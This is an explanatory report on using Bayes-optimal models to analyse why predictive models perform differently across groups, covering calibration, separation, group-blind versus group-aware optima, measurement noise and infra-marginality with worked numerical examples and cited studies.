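# Bayes-Optimal Models as a Benchmark for Fairness Analysis

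## What a Bayes-optimal model is and why fairness is analysed with one

A Bayes-optimal model is an ideal predictor. For each person, it returns the true probability of an outcome, such as a disease or a new arrest, given the information the model receives about that person. Statisticians compare real models against it. Researchers in machine learning fairness use it to find out why a model works worse for one group than for another.

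Many systems show gaps of that kind. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lists several. Five commercial speech transcription systems got far more words wrong for Black speakers than for white speakers, and three commercial gender classifiers had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for women overall. In medicine, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across patient subgroups. The share of patients with the condition also varied between subgroups, from 0.08 to 0.61. This may explain part of the spread in accuracy, but the paper concludes that it cannot explain all of it.

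It is hard to tell the cause of such a gap from its size. The developers may have had too few examples from the group, or may have chosen a model too simple to fit it. The data may cover the wrong people or record the outcome badly. Or the groups may really differ, in how often the outcome occurs or in how well the available information predicts it. These causes need different remedies. More X-rays will not help if the diagnoses attached to them are wrong, and a better architecture will not help if nobody measured the variables that predict the outcome in that group.

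### Inputs, scores and the optimum

This report uses the fairly standard notation of Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. X is the information the model receives about a person, Y is the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), and A is the person's group. The model uses X to compute a score R between 0 and 1. Whoever uses the model treats a score at or above a decision threshold as a positive prediction.

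A hypothetical clinic screens two groups of patients for a disease with a blood test that comes out either high or low. In each group, 80% of patients with a high result have the disease, as do 10% of those with a low result. Half the patients in group 1 test high, compared with only 10% in group 2.

The Bayes-optimal model is the function

$$f^*(X) = E[Y \mid X],$$

the average of Y among all people who share the same inputs. Because Y is either 0 or 1, that average is simply the probability of the outcome. In the clinic the model returns 0.8 for a high result and 0.1 for a low one. The inputs may also include the group, in which case the model returns $E[Y \mid X, A]$. In the clinic this changes nothing, since a given result carries the same risk in both groups.

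The rule that makes the fewest mistakes with these probabilities is to predict the outcome whenever its probability is at least one half. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) call this rule the "Bayes optimal classifier" in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*. A clinic that considers missed cases worse than false alarms would set a lower threshold, but the true probabilities would stay the same.

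Even the best rule makes mistakes. At a patient whose probability is 0.8 the best guess is "ill", and it is wrong 20% of the time. Writing C for the true probability, Sharma and colleagues give the error that remains as

$$\beta = E[\min(C,\, 1 - C)].$$

The Bayes error is the error rate of a Bayes-optimal model. Per 100 patients in group 1, the clinic's optimal model raises 10 false alarms among the 50 high results and misses 5 cases among the 50 low ones, so the Bayes error is 15%. In group 2 it raises 2 false alarms and misses 9 cases, so the Bayes error is 11%.

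Excess error is a real model's error minus the Bayes error, and an analyst can compute it overall or within one group. Suppose the clinic's actual software errs on 18% of patients in group 1 and 20% in group 2. The Bayes error is 15% for group 1 and 11% for group 2, so the software's excess error is 3 points and 9 points respectively. The software falls much further short of the optimum for group 2, even though its error rates for the two groups are similar.

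A Bayes-optimal model is especially useful for questions about groups because it makes the best possible prediction at every value of the inputs, and so is also the best on any collection of those values. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) state that a model is Bayes-optimal if and only if no other model has a lower loss on any subgroup that the inputs define. A Bayes-optimal model therefore does not sacrifice accuracy on one such subgroup to improve it on another.

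### Comparing groups

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a model's performance separately for each group and comparing the results. Barocas and colleagues use a test set of 100 cases, 90 from one group and 10 from another, to show why it is needed. A model that gets every case right in the larger group and every case wrong in the smaller one has an overall accuracy of 90%.

What to measure is less obvious. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. With a threshold of one half, the clinic's Bayes-optimal model gives these figures:

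| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high result | 50% | 10% |
| Base rate | 45% | 17% |
| Bayes error | 15% | 11% |
| True positive rate | 89% (40 of 45) | 47% (8 of 17) |
| False positive rate | 18% (10 of 55) | 2% (2 of 83) |

The remaining definitions concern the scores themselves. A model is calibrated if a share r of the people who score r have the outcome. The clinic's Bayes-optimal model is calibrated; for example, 80% of the patients who score 0.8 are ill. Every Bayes-optimal model is calibrated, but Pfohl and colleagues point out that a calibrated model need not be Bayes-optimal. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, give the example of a model that scores everyone with the average outcome in their group. In the clinic, each patient in group 1 would score 0.45 and each patient in group 2 would score 0.17.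 These scores are calibrated, but with a threshold of one half the clinic would never classify anyone as ill.

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group, but the score need not equal that frequency. If the clinic's software displayed 0.6 instead of 0.8 for every high result, the scores would no longer be calibrated, but people who scored 0.6 would still have the same risk in both groups.

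Separation requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, scores have the same distribution in every group. This implies equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. The clinic's optimal model violates separation because 89% of the ill patients in group 1 score 0.8, compared with 47% in group 2. This is a case of infra-marginality, which means that a group's error rates depend on how its members are spread over levels of risk.

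The best-known public dispute over fairness in prediction, retold in *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), concerned separation and sufficiency. COMPAS is a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, which is a failure of separation. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups, which is sufficiency. The two claims are compatible. In the clinic, the best model that the blood test permits also satisfies sufficiency but fails separation.

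### Three meanings of "perfect"

A "perfect" model can mean one that matches the true probabilities, one that predicts every outcome correctly, or one that reproduces its training data. A Bayes-optimal model is perfect only in the first sense. The clinic's Bayes-optimal model still misclassifies 15 in every 100 patients in group 1, because the blood test leaves uncertainty about who is ill.

Predicting every outcome correctly is a much stronger requirement than Bayes optimality. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use "perfect prediction" only for problems in which every person's probability, given the inputs, is exactly 0 or 1, which is the only case where the Bayes error is zero. Liu and colleagues warn in a footnote that their Bayes-optimal score is not the perfect predictor unless the inputs and the group determine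 the outcome.

Kleinberg and colleagues considered scores that are calibrated within each group and have equal averages across groups, both among people with the outcome and among people without it. They proved that such scores exist only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. A Bayes-optimal model therefore can't produce them when base rates differ and the Bayes error is above zero, though a reader who takes "Bayes-optimal" to mean "never wrong" will conclude that it can.

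Modern models often reproduce their training data, which is different from being Bayes-optimal. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, trained five kinds of learner on 4,096 examples of an artificial task in which each label had a 10% or 20% chance of being wrong, depending on the input. All five fitted the training labels almost exactly, including the wrong ones. On new data, the Bayes error was 0.15. The best learner, which was purpose-built, exceeded it by 0.001, and a fully grown decision tree exceeded it by 0.131, nearly doubling the error.

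Unlimited data would not necessarily close that gap. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new case the label of the most similar training case, so it reproduces its training data exactly. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) note in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* that its error can be nearly twice the Bayes error however many examples it has. Where the true probability is 0.2, the Bayes-optimal model is wrong 20% of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong whenever the new case and its neighbour have different labels, which has a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. Belkin and colleagues also proved that some other rules that fit every training label do reach the optimum with unlimited data, so a perfect fit to the training data does not show whether a model is close to optimal.

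A model that makes no errors on its training data can still make many on new cases, especially for some groups. In one experiment in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), such a model was wrong on 9.0% of new cases on average and on more than 48% of those from the group with the highest error rate.

### The argument for analysing the optimum

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) says that the Bayes-optimal model is typically unavailable in practice, so experimenters often cannot measure directly how much of a model's error is irreducible. Pfohl and colleagues still defend analysing it. They write that problems that appear at the optimum remain even with arbitrarily large datasets, with models that fit the data well, and with data that developers have taken care to make representative.

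More data and better fitting help by moving a model's scores towards the true probabilities. A Bayes-optimal model's scores already equal those probabilities, so neither remedy can remove a gap that remains in such a model. Kleinberg and colleagues had used the same idea in a footnote nine years earlier. Their proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, and they note that this only strengthens the limits they derive, since anyone working with estimates is in a worse position.

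Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put the argument into a formula. They split a group's expected error into noise (N), which is the group's Bayes error, bias (B), which comes from a type of model that cannot fit the group, and variance (V), which comes from the accident of which training examples the developers happened to draw. The gap between groups 0 and 1 is then

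$$\left| (N_0 - N_1) + (B_0 - B_1) + (V_0 - V_1) \right|.$$

A Bayes-optimal model has no bias or variance, so its expected gap between groups comes only from the difference in noise. If the noise differs, a model can have an expected gap of zero only if it receives more information or has some bias or variance. In the clinic example, the Bayes errors are 15% for group 1 and 11% for group 2, and the only way to equalise the error rates without another test is to misdiagnose more patients in group 2. A poor model might already have equal error rates, and improving it would then open a gap.

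In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and He (2023) make much the same distinction in different terms. They call discrimination aleatoric if it is inherent in the data distribution and epistemic if it comes from decisions during model development.

Pfohl and colleagues note that an analyst can go wrong by applying results about the Bayes-optimal model to a model that fits poorly. The risk is greatest with controlled evaluation, which compares groups after reweighting the data to match them on some variable, because it does not reliably distinguish errors caused by poor fit from errors that would persist at the optimum. They leave a method for separating the two to future work. They also restrict their findings to settings in which predicting as accurately as possible for every group serves fairness, and they caution against assuming that it does.

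With those conditions in place, the possible causes of a gap sort themselves as follows:

| Cause of the gap | At the optimum | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples from one group | Vanishes | More examples from that group |
| Chance variation between training samples | Vanishes | More examples overall |
| A model too inflexible to fit one group | Vanishes | A richer type of model |
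| Inputs that predict less well in one group | Remains | New measurements |
| Groups that differ in their spread of risk | May remain | Change in the circumstances behind the risk |
| Data that omit or misrepresent some people | May remain | Different data collection |
| An outcome recorded wrongly in one group | May remain | Better records |

A Bayes-optimal model still reflects faults in its data, because unlimited data from a bad source yield the optimum for that source. Jones and Glocker (2025) make this point about medical images in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, where a "perfect" model is one that makes no errors on its own dataset. In one of their examples, a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less reliably in some languages than in others, so a model that fits those diagnoses perfectly will repeat the mistakes. Globus-Harris and colleagues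 acknowledge the same limit in their own method, which pays outsiders to find subgroups where a model could do better. The method cannot detect that the developers sampled the wrong members of a group or never gathered the inputs that matter for it. Still, they regard a group's error that stays high after many people have searched as evidence that the group needs better data.

Unlimited data removes the shortage of examples from an under-represented group, but the group can still fare badly under a Bayes-optimal model, depending on which inputs the model receives. If the same inputs carry a different risk in the smaller group and the model has no access to group membership, the best it can do is predict the average risk for everyone with those inputs. The larger group dominates that average.

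## Specifying the benchmark: which inputs the ideal model may see

Before comparing a real model with the optimal one, an analyst must decide which inputs the optimal model may use. The true probability of an outcome is conditional on the inputs, so each set of inputs has its own Bayes-optimal model and Bayes error.

Suppose the clinic buys a scanner and scans every patient whose blood test is high. Of these patients, half of the healthy ones and none of the ill ones have a clear scan. Per 100 patients in group 1, the optimal model now raises 5 false alarms instead of 10 and still misses 5 cases, so the Bayes error falls from 15% to 10%. In group 2, false alarms fall from 2 to 1 and missed cases stay at 9, so the Bayes error falls from 11% to 10%. The optimal model now has the same error rate in both groups, without any extra mistakes in group 2.

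Extra inputs never raise the Bayes error, since the best model can ignore them, but they may help one group more than another, which can open or close a gap in error between groups. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) gives examples from linear models of US workers. In North Dakota, information about education reduced prediction error about three times as much for women as for men, and age was about ten times as predictive for non-white workers as for white workers. With four features instead of one, the imbalance by race was smaller, but one racial group still gained about three times as much as the other.

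Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, define irreducible error as the variation in outcomes among people who share the same value of every input. It depends on the inputs and the outcome, not on the number of training cases or the choice of algorithm. They studied a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict children's school grades at age 15 from 12,942 survey answers gathered between birth and age 9. The best entry had an R² of 0.19 on new cases, where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect prediction.

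To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. A boy they call Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 but had 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term when his grades were measured he had moved to the basement, where he often played video games during lessons. No survey at age 9 could have recorded that. In other cases, the surveyors left out an important question they could have asked, or recorded an answer too coarsely. These two kinds of error are irreducible only for someone limited to the existing survey.

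Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such errors irreducible without qualification, because such claims are "entirely conditional on information sets". They reserve "aleatoric" for the randomness that would remain if researchers measured everything relevant perfectly, and argue that nobody can know how much there is. Wang and colleagues' "aleatoric discrimination" is a weaker notion, since it is inherent only in a given data distribution, and different inputs might reduce it. A fairness analysis can therefore call a gap irreducible only relative to the inputs it used.

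### With or without group membership

The group-blind optimum is $E[Y \mid X]$, and the group-aware optimum is $E[Y \mid X, A]$. They are related by

$$E[Y \mid X] = \sum_a P(A = a \mid X)\, E[Y \mid X, A = a].$$

In words, the group-blind optimum averages the groups' risks, and weights each group by its share of the people who have those inputs.

The two optima coincide exactly when Y is independent of A given X, meaning that once a person's inputs are known, their group adds no information about the outcome. Under this condition, every group has the same risk at each value of X, so averaging across groups changes nothing. Conversely, if the optima coincide, each group's risk must equal the average, and because Y is either 0 or 1, equal risks imply independence. The clinic meets the condition because a given blood result carries the same risk in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues examined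 several ways groups can differ and found that, when the data are representative, the condition holds only under covariate shift. In that case, groups differ in their inputs, but the same inputs carry the same risk.

Suppose that equal numbers of people from two groups share one value of X, and that the true risk is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. The group-blind optimum predicts 0.45 for everyone, which is 0.15 too low for the higher-risk group and 0.15 too high for the lower-risk group. Even infinite data would not remove these errors, because more data only bring an estimate closer to 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, the group-blind optimum flags nobody, so it is wrong about 60% of the higher-risk group and 30% of the lower-risk group. The group-aware optimum flags only the higher-risk group, which reduces that group's error to 40% and leaves the lower-risk group's error at 30%. The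 Bayes error at this value of X therefore drops from 45% to 35%.

The errors are more unequal when the groups differ in size. If the higher-risk group makes up a tenth of the people with these inputs, the group-blind optimum is 0.33, which is 0.27 too low for that group and 0.03 too high for everyone else.

A Bayes-optimal model is the best possible model for every subgroup that its inputs define, but not necessarily for groups that the inputs don't distinguish. The group-blind optimum is still calibrated in the population as a whole. In the example with equal numbers, 45% of all the people who score 0.45 have the outcome, but the model isn't calibrated within either group.

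A model trained without the group column may still be able to infer group membership from its other inputs. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) note in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that nearly every commonly used variable is at least partly correlated with group membership. If the remaining inputs together identify the group completely, the optimal group-blind and group-aware models are the same.

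Corbett-Davies and Goel's main example is COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, where the score did not use gender. Among defendants with a score of seven, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded version of the paper, put the rates at about 55% and 65%, which does not change the argument. Women who scored seven reoffended about as often as men who scored five, and a gap of about two points held across the range of scores. A court that used the scores without regard to gender would therefore hold women to a stricter standard than men. If gender were included, the court could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

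Nobody has shown that COMPAS is optimal for its inputs, so a better gender-neutral model might have a smaller gap. But Corbett-Davies and Goel also cite studies from many jurisdictions in which women reoffended less often than men after adjusting for criminal history, age and substance use. This suggests that gender would add information to any model built on the usual inputs.

The same problem arises with race in diabetes screening. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk for 18,000 American adults from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. They assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. For a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the race-blind model estimated a risk of 1.15%, but the true rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2%. For a 40-year-old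 white patient with an index of 20.5, it estimated 1.9%, but the true rate among white patients with that score was 1.3%. Both patients would get the wrong advice. Under the race-blind model, nearly 14% of all the Asian patients would not be screened although they could expect to benefit, and about 9% of all the white patients would be screened although they could expect to be worse off for it.

### Arguments for a group-blind model

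Despite these errors, there are serious reasons to leave group membership out, one of which is legal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that American courts give heightened scrutiny to government policies that explicitly refer to race or gender, and that many statutes similarly restrict private companies. In 2023 the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, and at least seven states forbid insurers from setting car premiums by gender. But Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women, and in *State v. Loomis* (2016) the state's supreme court upheld the practice because it promotes accuracy. The defendant had challenged it on due process grounds, so the court did not decide whether it violates equal protection.

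Stigma is another reason to exclude race or gender. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worry that race-specific risk scores in medicine could encourage false and harmful claims about inherent differences between races, and that gender-specific scores in court could reduce trust in the justice system. Manski (2021) opposes race-free scores in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, but reports that some patients fear others will misuse data on their race, and calls the fear understandable given American history. Some medical bodies have acted on such objections. For example, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended dropping race from the standard estimate of kidney function, partly on the ground that race is a social and not a biological construct.

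People may also accept the use of some attributes but not others. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with human subjects on tools that predict reoffending. They concluded that age and sex should count when judging whether two defendants are similar, but race should not.

Manski replies that a clinician who knows the true risks can never do worse for patients by using more information, and does better whenever the information changes the best treatment. A clinician can use race as a predictor without deciding whether race is biological or social. Doctors already use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from genes and how much from a shared environment. Prediction doesn't require a causal link either. Manski argues that anyone who wants to exclude race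 should explain why the social benefit outweighs the harm to care.

Manski's argument is a good answer to the claim that race, as a social category, has no place in a prediction. It is a weaker answer to the fear of misuse, because Manski assumes that clinicians have accurate probabilities and act only in their patients' interests, and people who fear misuse doubt that assumption.

The size of the harm also varies widely. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no group-blind policy can maximise utility if true risks vary enough among people with the same group-blind score. The theorem doesn't quantify the lost utility. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) estimated the average gain from adding race at 0.015 times the cost of a screening, or about $1.50 a person if a screening costs $100. The gain is small because most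 of the patients whose advice changes have risks near 1.5%, where the costs and benefits of screening roughly balance.

For lung cancer screening, however, *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* found that removing race and ethnicity substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible.

Including race can also make a group worse off by some measures. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models, with and without race, that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Adding race left overall accuracy at 76.75%, but the share of admitted Black patients whom the model flagged fell from 53.5% to 43.2%. False alarms among Black patients also fell, and accuracy for them barely changed. Whether the model that includes race is better for Black patients depends on how the hospital uses the prediction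 and whether past admissions reflected medical need.

An analyst can calculate both optima even where the law rules out using the group-aware one, and the difference between them shows how much each group loses when the model leaves out group membership. As a simple check, Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest regressing the outcome on the score and group membership to see whether the coefficient on membership is close to zero. They compared predicted and observed rates of high medical costs for about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients, and found that a race-blind model was well calibrated for both groups. Race added little information there, so the choice between the two optima hardly mattered.

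### Choosing and measuring the other features

The remaining inputs need as much care as group membership, because a narrow set of inputs can make discrimination look optimal. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a bank that estimates default risk only from ZIP codes. Black and white applicants from the same ZIP code default equally often, but Black applicants tend to live in ZIP codes with high default rates. The estimates are calibrated for both groups, but the bank can use them to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many whose income and credit history would have qualified them.

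This model is Bayes-optimal given ZIP codes alone. Adding race would not improve it, because race does not help predict default once the ZIP code is known. An analyst who accepted the bank's choice of inputs would find no excess error. The analyst can detect the discrimination only by comparing the model with a benchmark that includes the information the bank ignored.

Measuring a feature poorly has a similar effect to leaving it out. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained a diabetes model on imprecise ages and body mass indexes for Asian patients. The scores were still calibrated, but imprecise inputs pull risk estimates towards the average, and 97% of Asian patients scored above the screening threshold, compared with 81% with accurate measurements.

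In that example only one group had bad measurements, but a gap can arise even when the measurements are equally noisy for everyone, as *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) showed. In its model, each person has a true feature z, such as knowledge of a subject, and the outcome is an exact linear function of it, $y = \beta z + \alpha$, with the same β and α in both groups. The predictor receives only $x = z + u$, where u is random noise that averages zero and is independent of everything else. The errors differ between groups even though both have infinite data and correctly recorded outcomes.

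The reason is that a high reading is partly luck, so the best prediction lies closer to the average than the reading does. For a single feature, the best straight line has the slope

$$\hat\beta = (1 - \lambda)\beta, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_u^2},$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of the true feature across the whole population and $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation bias. If β is positive, the line makes predictions that are too low on average for a group whose mean is above the population's, and too high for a group whose mean is below it.

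Write Δμ for the difference between the groups' means, Δσ² for the difference between their variances, and $p_1 - p_0$ for the difference between their shares of the population. When the predictor does not receive the group, Khani and Liang's formulas for one feature are

$$\text{gap in average error} = |\lambda\beta\,\Delta\mu|,$$

$$\text{gap in squared error} = \left|\lambda^2\beta^2\,\Delta\sigma^2 - (p_1 - p_0)(\lambda\beta\,\Delta\mu)^2\right|.$$

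The gap in average error depends on the difference in means. The gap in squared error depends on the difference in variances and, if the groups differ in size, also on the difference in means, because the smaller group's mean is further from the population average.

When the predictor also receives the group, the line can have a different intercept for each group. The gap in average error disappears, and the gap in squared error becomes $\lambda'^2\beta^2|\Delta\sigma^2|$, where λ′ is λ computed with the average variance within groups in place of $\sigma_z^2$.

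In a numerical example based on theirs, y equals z and the noise has a variance of 1. Two thirds of people belong to a group with mean 1 and variance 0.5, and the rest to a group with mean 4 and variance 1, all normally distributed. The results are as follows:

| Predictor | Average error, larger group | Average error, smaller group | Squared error, larger group | Squared error, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
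| Best line without the group | 0.27 too high | 0.55 too low | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Best line with the group | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Group-aware optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Khani and Liang's results concern the best straight line, which is not always the Bayes-optimal model. The last row of the table gives the true group-aware optimum, which also adjusts the slope for each group. Its errors still differ between groups, so the gap is not just a side effect of using straight lines.

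Adding the group as an input helps both groups, but two people with the same true z now receive predictions that differ by 1.8 on average if they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang call a difference in loss between such people counterfactual loss discrepancy. They acknowledge a long-standing objection that it makes little sense to ask what would happen to a person if their race or sex were different.

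The example also shows how group membership can become predictive without a direct link to the outcome. For someone with a reading of 3, the group-aware optimum predicts 1.67 in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. It would predict 3 in both groups if the reading were exact. Noise breaks the independence of Y and A given X, and better measurement can restore it. Manski similarly suggests that in medicine, data on patients' DNA and surroundings might one day make race irrelevant to a risk score.

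Noise also affects how long a gap lasts. If the groups' means become equal after training, the average errors of a line fitted without group membership are immediately equal across groups. A line fitted with group membership still applies the old difference in means, and the resulting gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/K as developers add K batches of new data. This is another reason to leave group membership out where groups are changing quickly.

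Khani and Liang tested the theory on three datasets, one of which they split in two ways. They added increasing amounts of random noise to every feature except group membership and fitted linear models with and without that feature. The differences in the table are in standardised units.

| Outcome and groups | Records | Difference in mean outcome | Difference in variance | Gap in average error, group left out | Gap in squared error |
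|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rate, by communities' racial make-up | 1,994 | 1.10 | 0.96 | Grew | Grew |
| Law students' grades, by race | 20,798 | 0.87 | 0.01 | Grew | Grew only with the group left out |
| School pupils' grades, by sex | 649 | 0.26 | 0.12 | Grew | Did not grow |
| Law students' grades, by sex | 20,798 | 0.005 | 0.04 | Did not grow | Did not grow |

The pattern fits the formulas. Noise increased the squared-error gap by race because the groups differed in size (white students made up 86% of the law school data), and including race removed that effect. Khani and Liang point out that the data do not meet the theory's assumptions, since the true relationships are not linear and some features may already have been worse for one group. The experiments therefore show what happens when noise increases, but not how much of the original gaps came from noise.

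Collecting data on more people would not remove this kind of gap, and neither would training a separate model for each group. Khani and Liang suggest measuring the same feature more than once, which would let developers estimate the noise and correct for it.

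## Which differences between groups remain at the optimum

Better measurement can close some gaps between groups. Others remain even when a model gives every person the right probability, because groups differ in the share of their members at high or low risk. A worked example shows that these gaps can be large.

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each. The outcome could be a hospital readmission, a loan default or a new arrest. The model's inputs sort people into risk levels of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. People with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups, so the group-blind and group-aware optima are the same model. The groups differ only in how many members they have at each level.

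| True risk | People in A | With the outcome | People in B | With the outcome | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 20 | 700 | 70 | No |
| 0.4 | 400 | 160 | 200 | 80 | No |
| 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 | Yes |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 230 | |

The Bayes-optimal model flags everyone whose risk is above 0.5. In group A it flags 400 people, 80 of whom do not have the outcome, and misses the 180 people with the outcome at the two lower risk levels, for a total of 260 mistakes. In group B it wrongly flags 20 people and misses 150, for a total of 170 mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

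| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 23% |
| Error rate | 26% | 17% |
| True positive rate | 64% (320 of 500) | 35% (80 of 230) |
| False positive rate | 16% (80 of 500) | 2.6% (20 of 770) |
| Precision | 80% (320 of 400) | 80% (80 of 100) |

The model's probabilities are exactly right in both groups. In each group, for example, 40% of the people who score 0.4 have the outcome. More data would not change the scores, and no other model with the same inputs would make fewer mistakes in either group. Even so, the model makes more mistakes in group A, where its false positive rate is six times as high as in group B. In group B, it misses almost two thirds of the people who have the outcome. An auditor who saw only these rates might suspect that the model works badly for one of the groups, but would find it hard to say which.

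Real models can show a similar pattern. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports generally good calibration across racial groups. Without race as an input, the model flagged 65% of the white patients who were later admitted and 49% of the Hispanic patients who were. But it was more accurate for Hispanic patients (80%) than for white patients (75%). The published rates imply that about 44% of the white patients and 25% of the Hispanic patients were admitted, so the admission rates differ in the same direction as the rates for A and B. A calibrated model need not be optimal, so part of the gap could still be excess error.

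### Infra-marginality

At each level of risk, the optimal model is wrong equally often in both groups: for 10% of people at 0.1, 40% at 0.4 and 20% at 0.8. A group's error rate is the average of these figures, weighted by the share of its members at each level:

$$\text{A: } 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.4 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 26\%$$

$$\text{B: } 0.7 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 17\%$$

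Group A has the higher error rate mainly because it has twice as many people at 0.4, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

The other rates work in the same way. Let C be a person's true probability, t the decision threshold and $E_g$ the average over group g. At the optimum,

$$\text{TPR}_g = \frac{E_g[C \cdot 1(C \ge t)]}{E_g[C]}, \qquad \text{FPR}_g = \frac{E_g[(1-C) \cdot 1(C \ge t)]}{E_g[1-C]},$$

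where 1(C ≥ t) equals 1 for people whom the model flags and 0 for everyone else. Once the threshold is fixed, both rates depend only on the group's risk distribution.

The name infra-marginality comes from economics. The margin is the threshold, where a decision could go either way. An analyst checking whether two groups face the same standard needs to know how the decision-maker treats people near the threshold, but error rates also count people far from it.

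A group's false positive rate can therefore change even if the model's decision about each person stays the same. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine that prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and that the people newly arrested are at low risk of violent crime. The false positive rate for Black defendants falls because the new arrests add many people whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, even though the policy arguably harms Black people. Similarly, if 1,000 more people with a risk of 0.1 joined group A, its false positive rate would drop from 16% to 5.7%.

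One group can have a higher false positive rate than another even when the inputs are no less informative for it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the risk of arrest for a violent offence among defendants in Broward County, Florida. They measured predictive power by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. The researchers then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by replacing high and low scores with their average. The false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

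### From outcome tests to algorithms

Economists encountered this problem when they tested human decisions for discrimination. A bank may approve minority applicants less often because those applicants are less creditworthy in ways the analyst cannot see. Gary Becker, in work going back to 1957, proposed looking instead at what happens after approval. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the bank has probably held minority applicants to a stricter standard. Researchers later applied this "outcome test" to police searches. If searches of minority drivers find contraband less often, officers probably search those drivers on weaker evidence.

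*Outcome Tests of Racial Disparities in Police Practices* (Ayres, 2002) explains how the outcome test can mislead. The success rate of searches is an average over everyone searched, so it doesn't measure how suspicious a driver has to be before an officer searches. *On Outcome Tests of Bias* traces the same objection to Peterson (1981) and Heckman (1998).

Suppose the outcome in the worked example is carrying contraband, and officers search everyone whose risk is above 0.3. They search 800 people in group A and find contraband on 480, a success rate of 60%. In group B they search 300 people and find it on 160, or 53%. Someone applying the outcome test would conclude that officers set a lower threshold for group B, although they used the same threshold for everyone. With a threshold of 0.5 the success rates would be equal, but only because everyone above that threshold has the same risk.

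Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that the same search and success rates can result from discrimination against either group. They describe two hypothetical situations in which police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. In one, officers search red drivers whose risk of carrying contraband is above 30% and blue drivers whose risk is above 35%, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the other, the thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so they discriminate against blue drivers.

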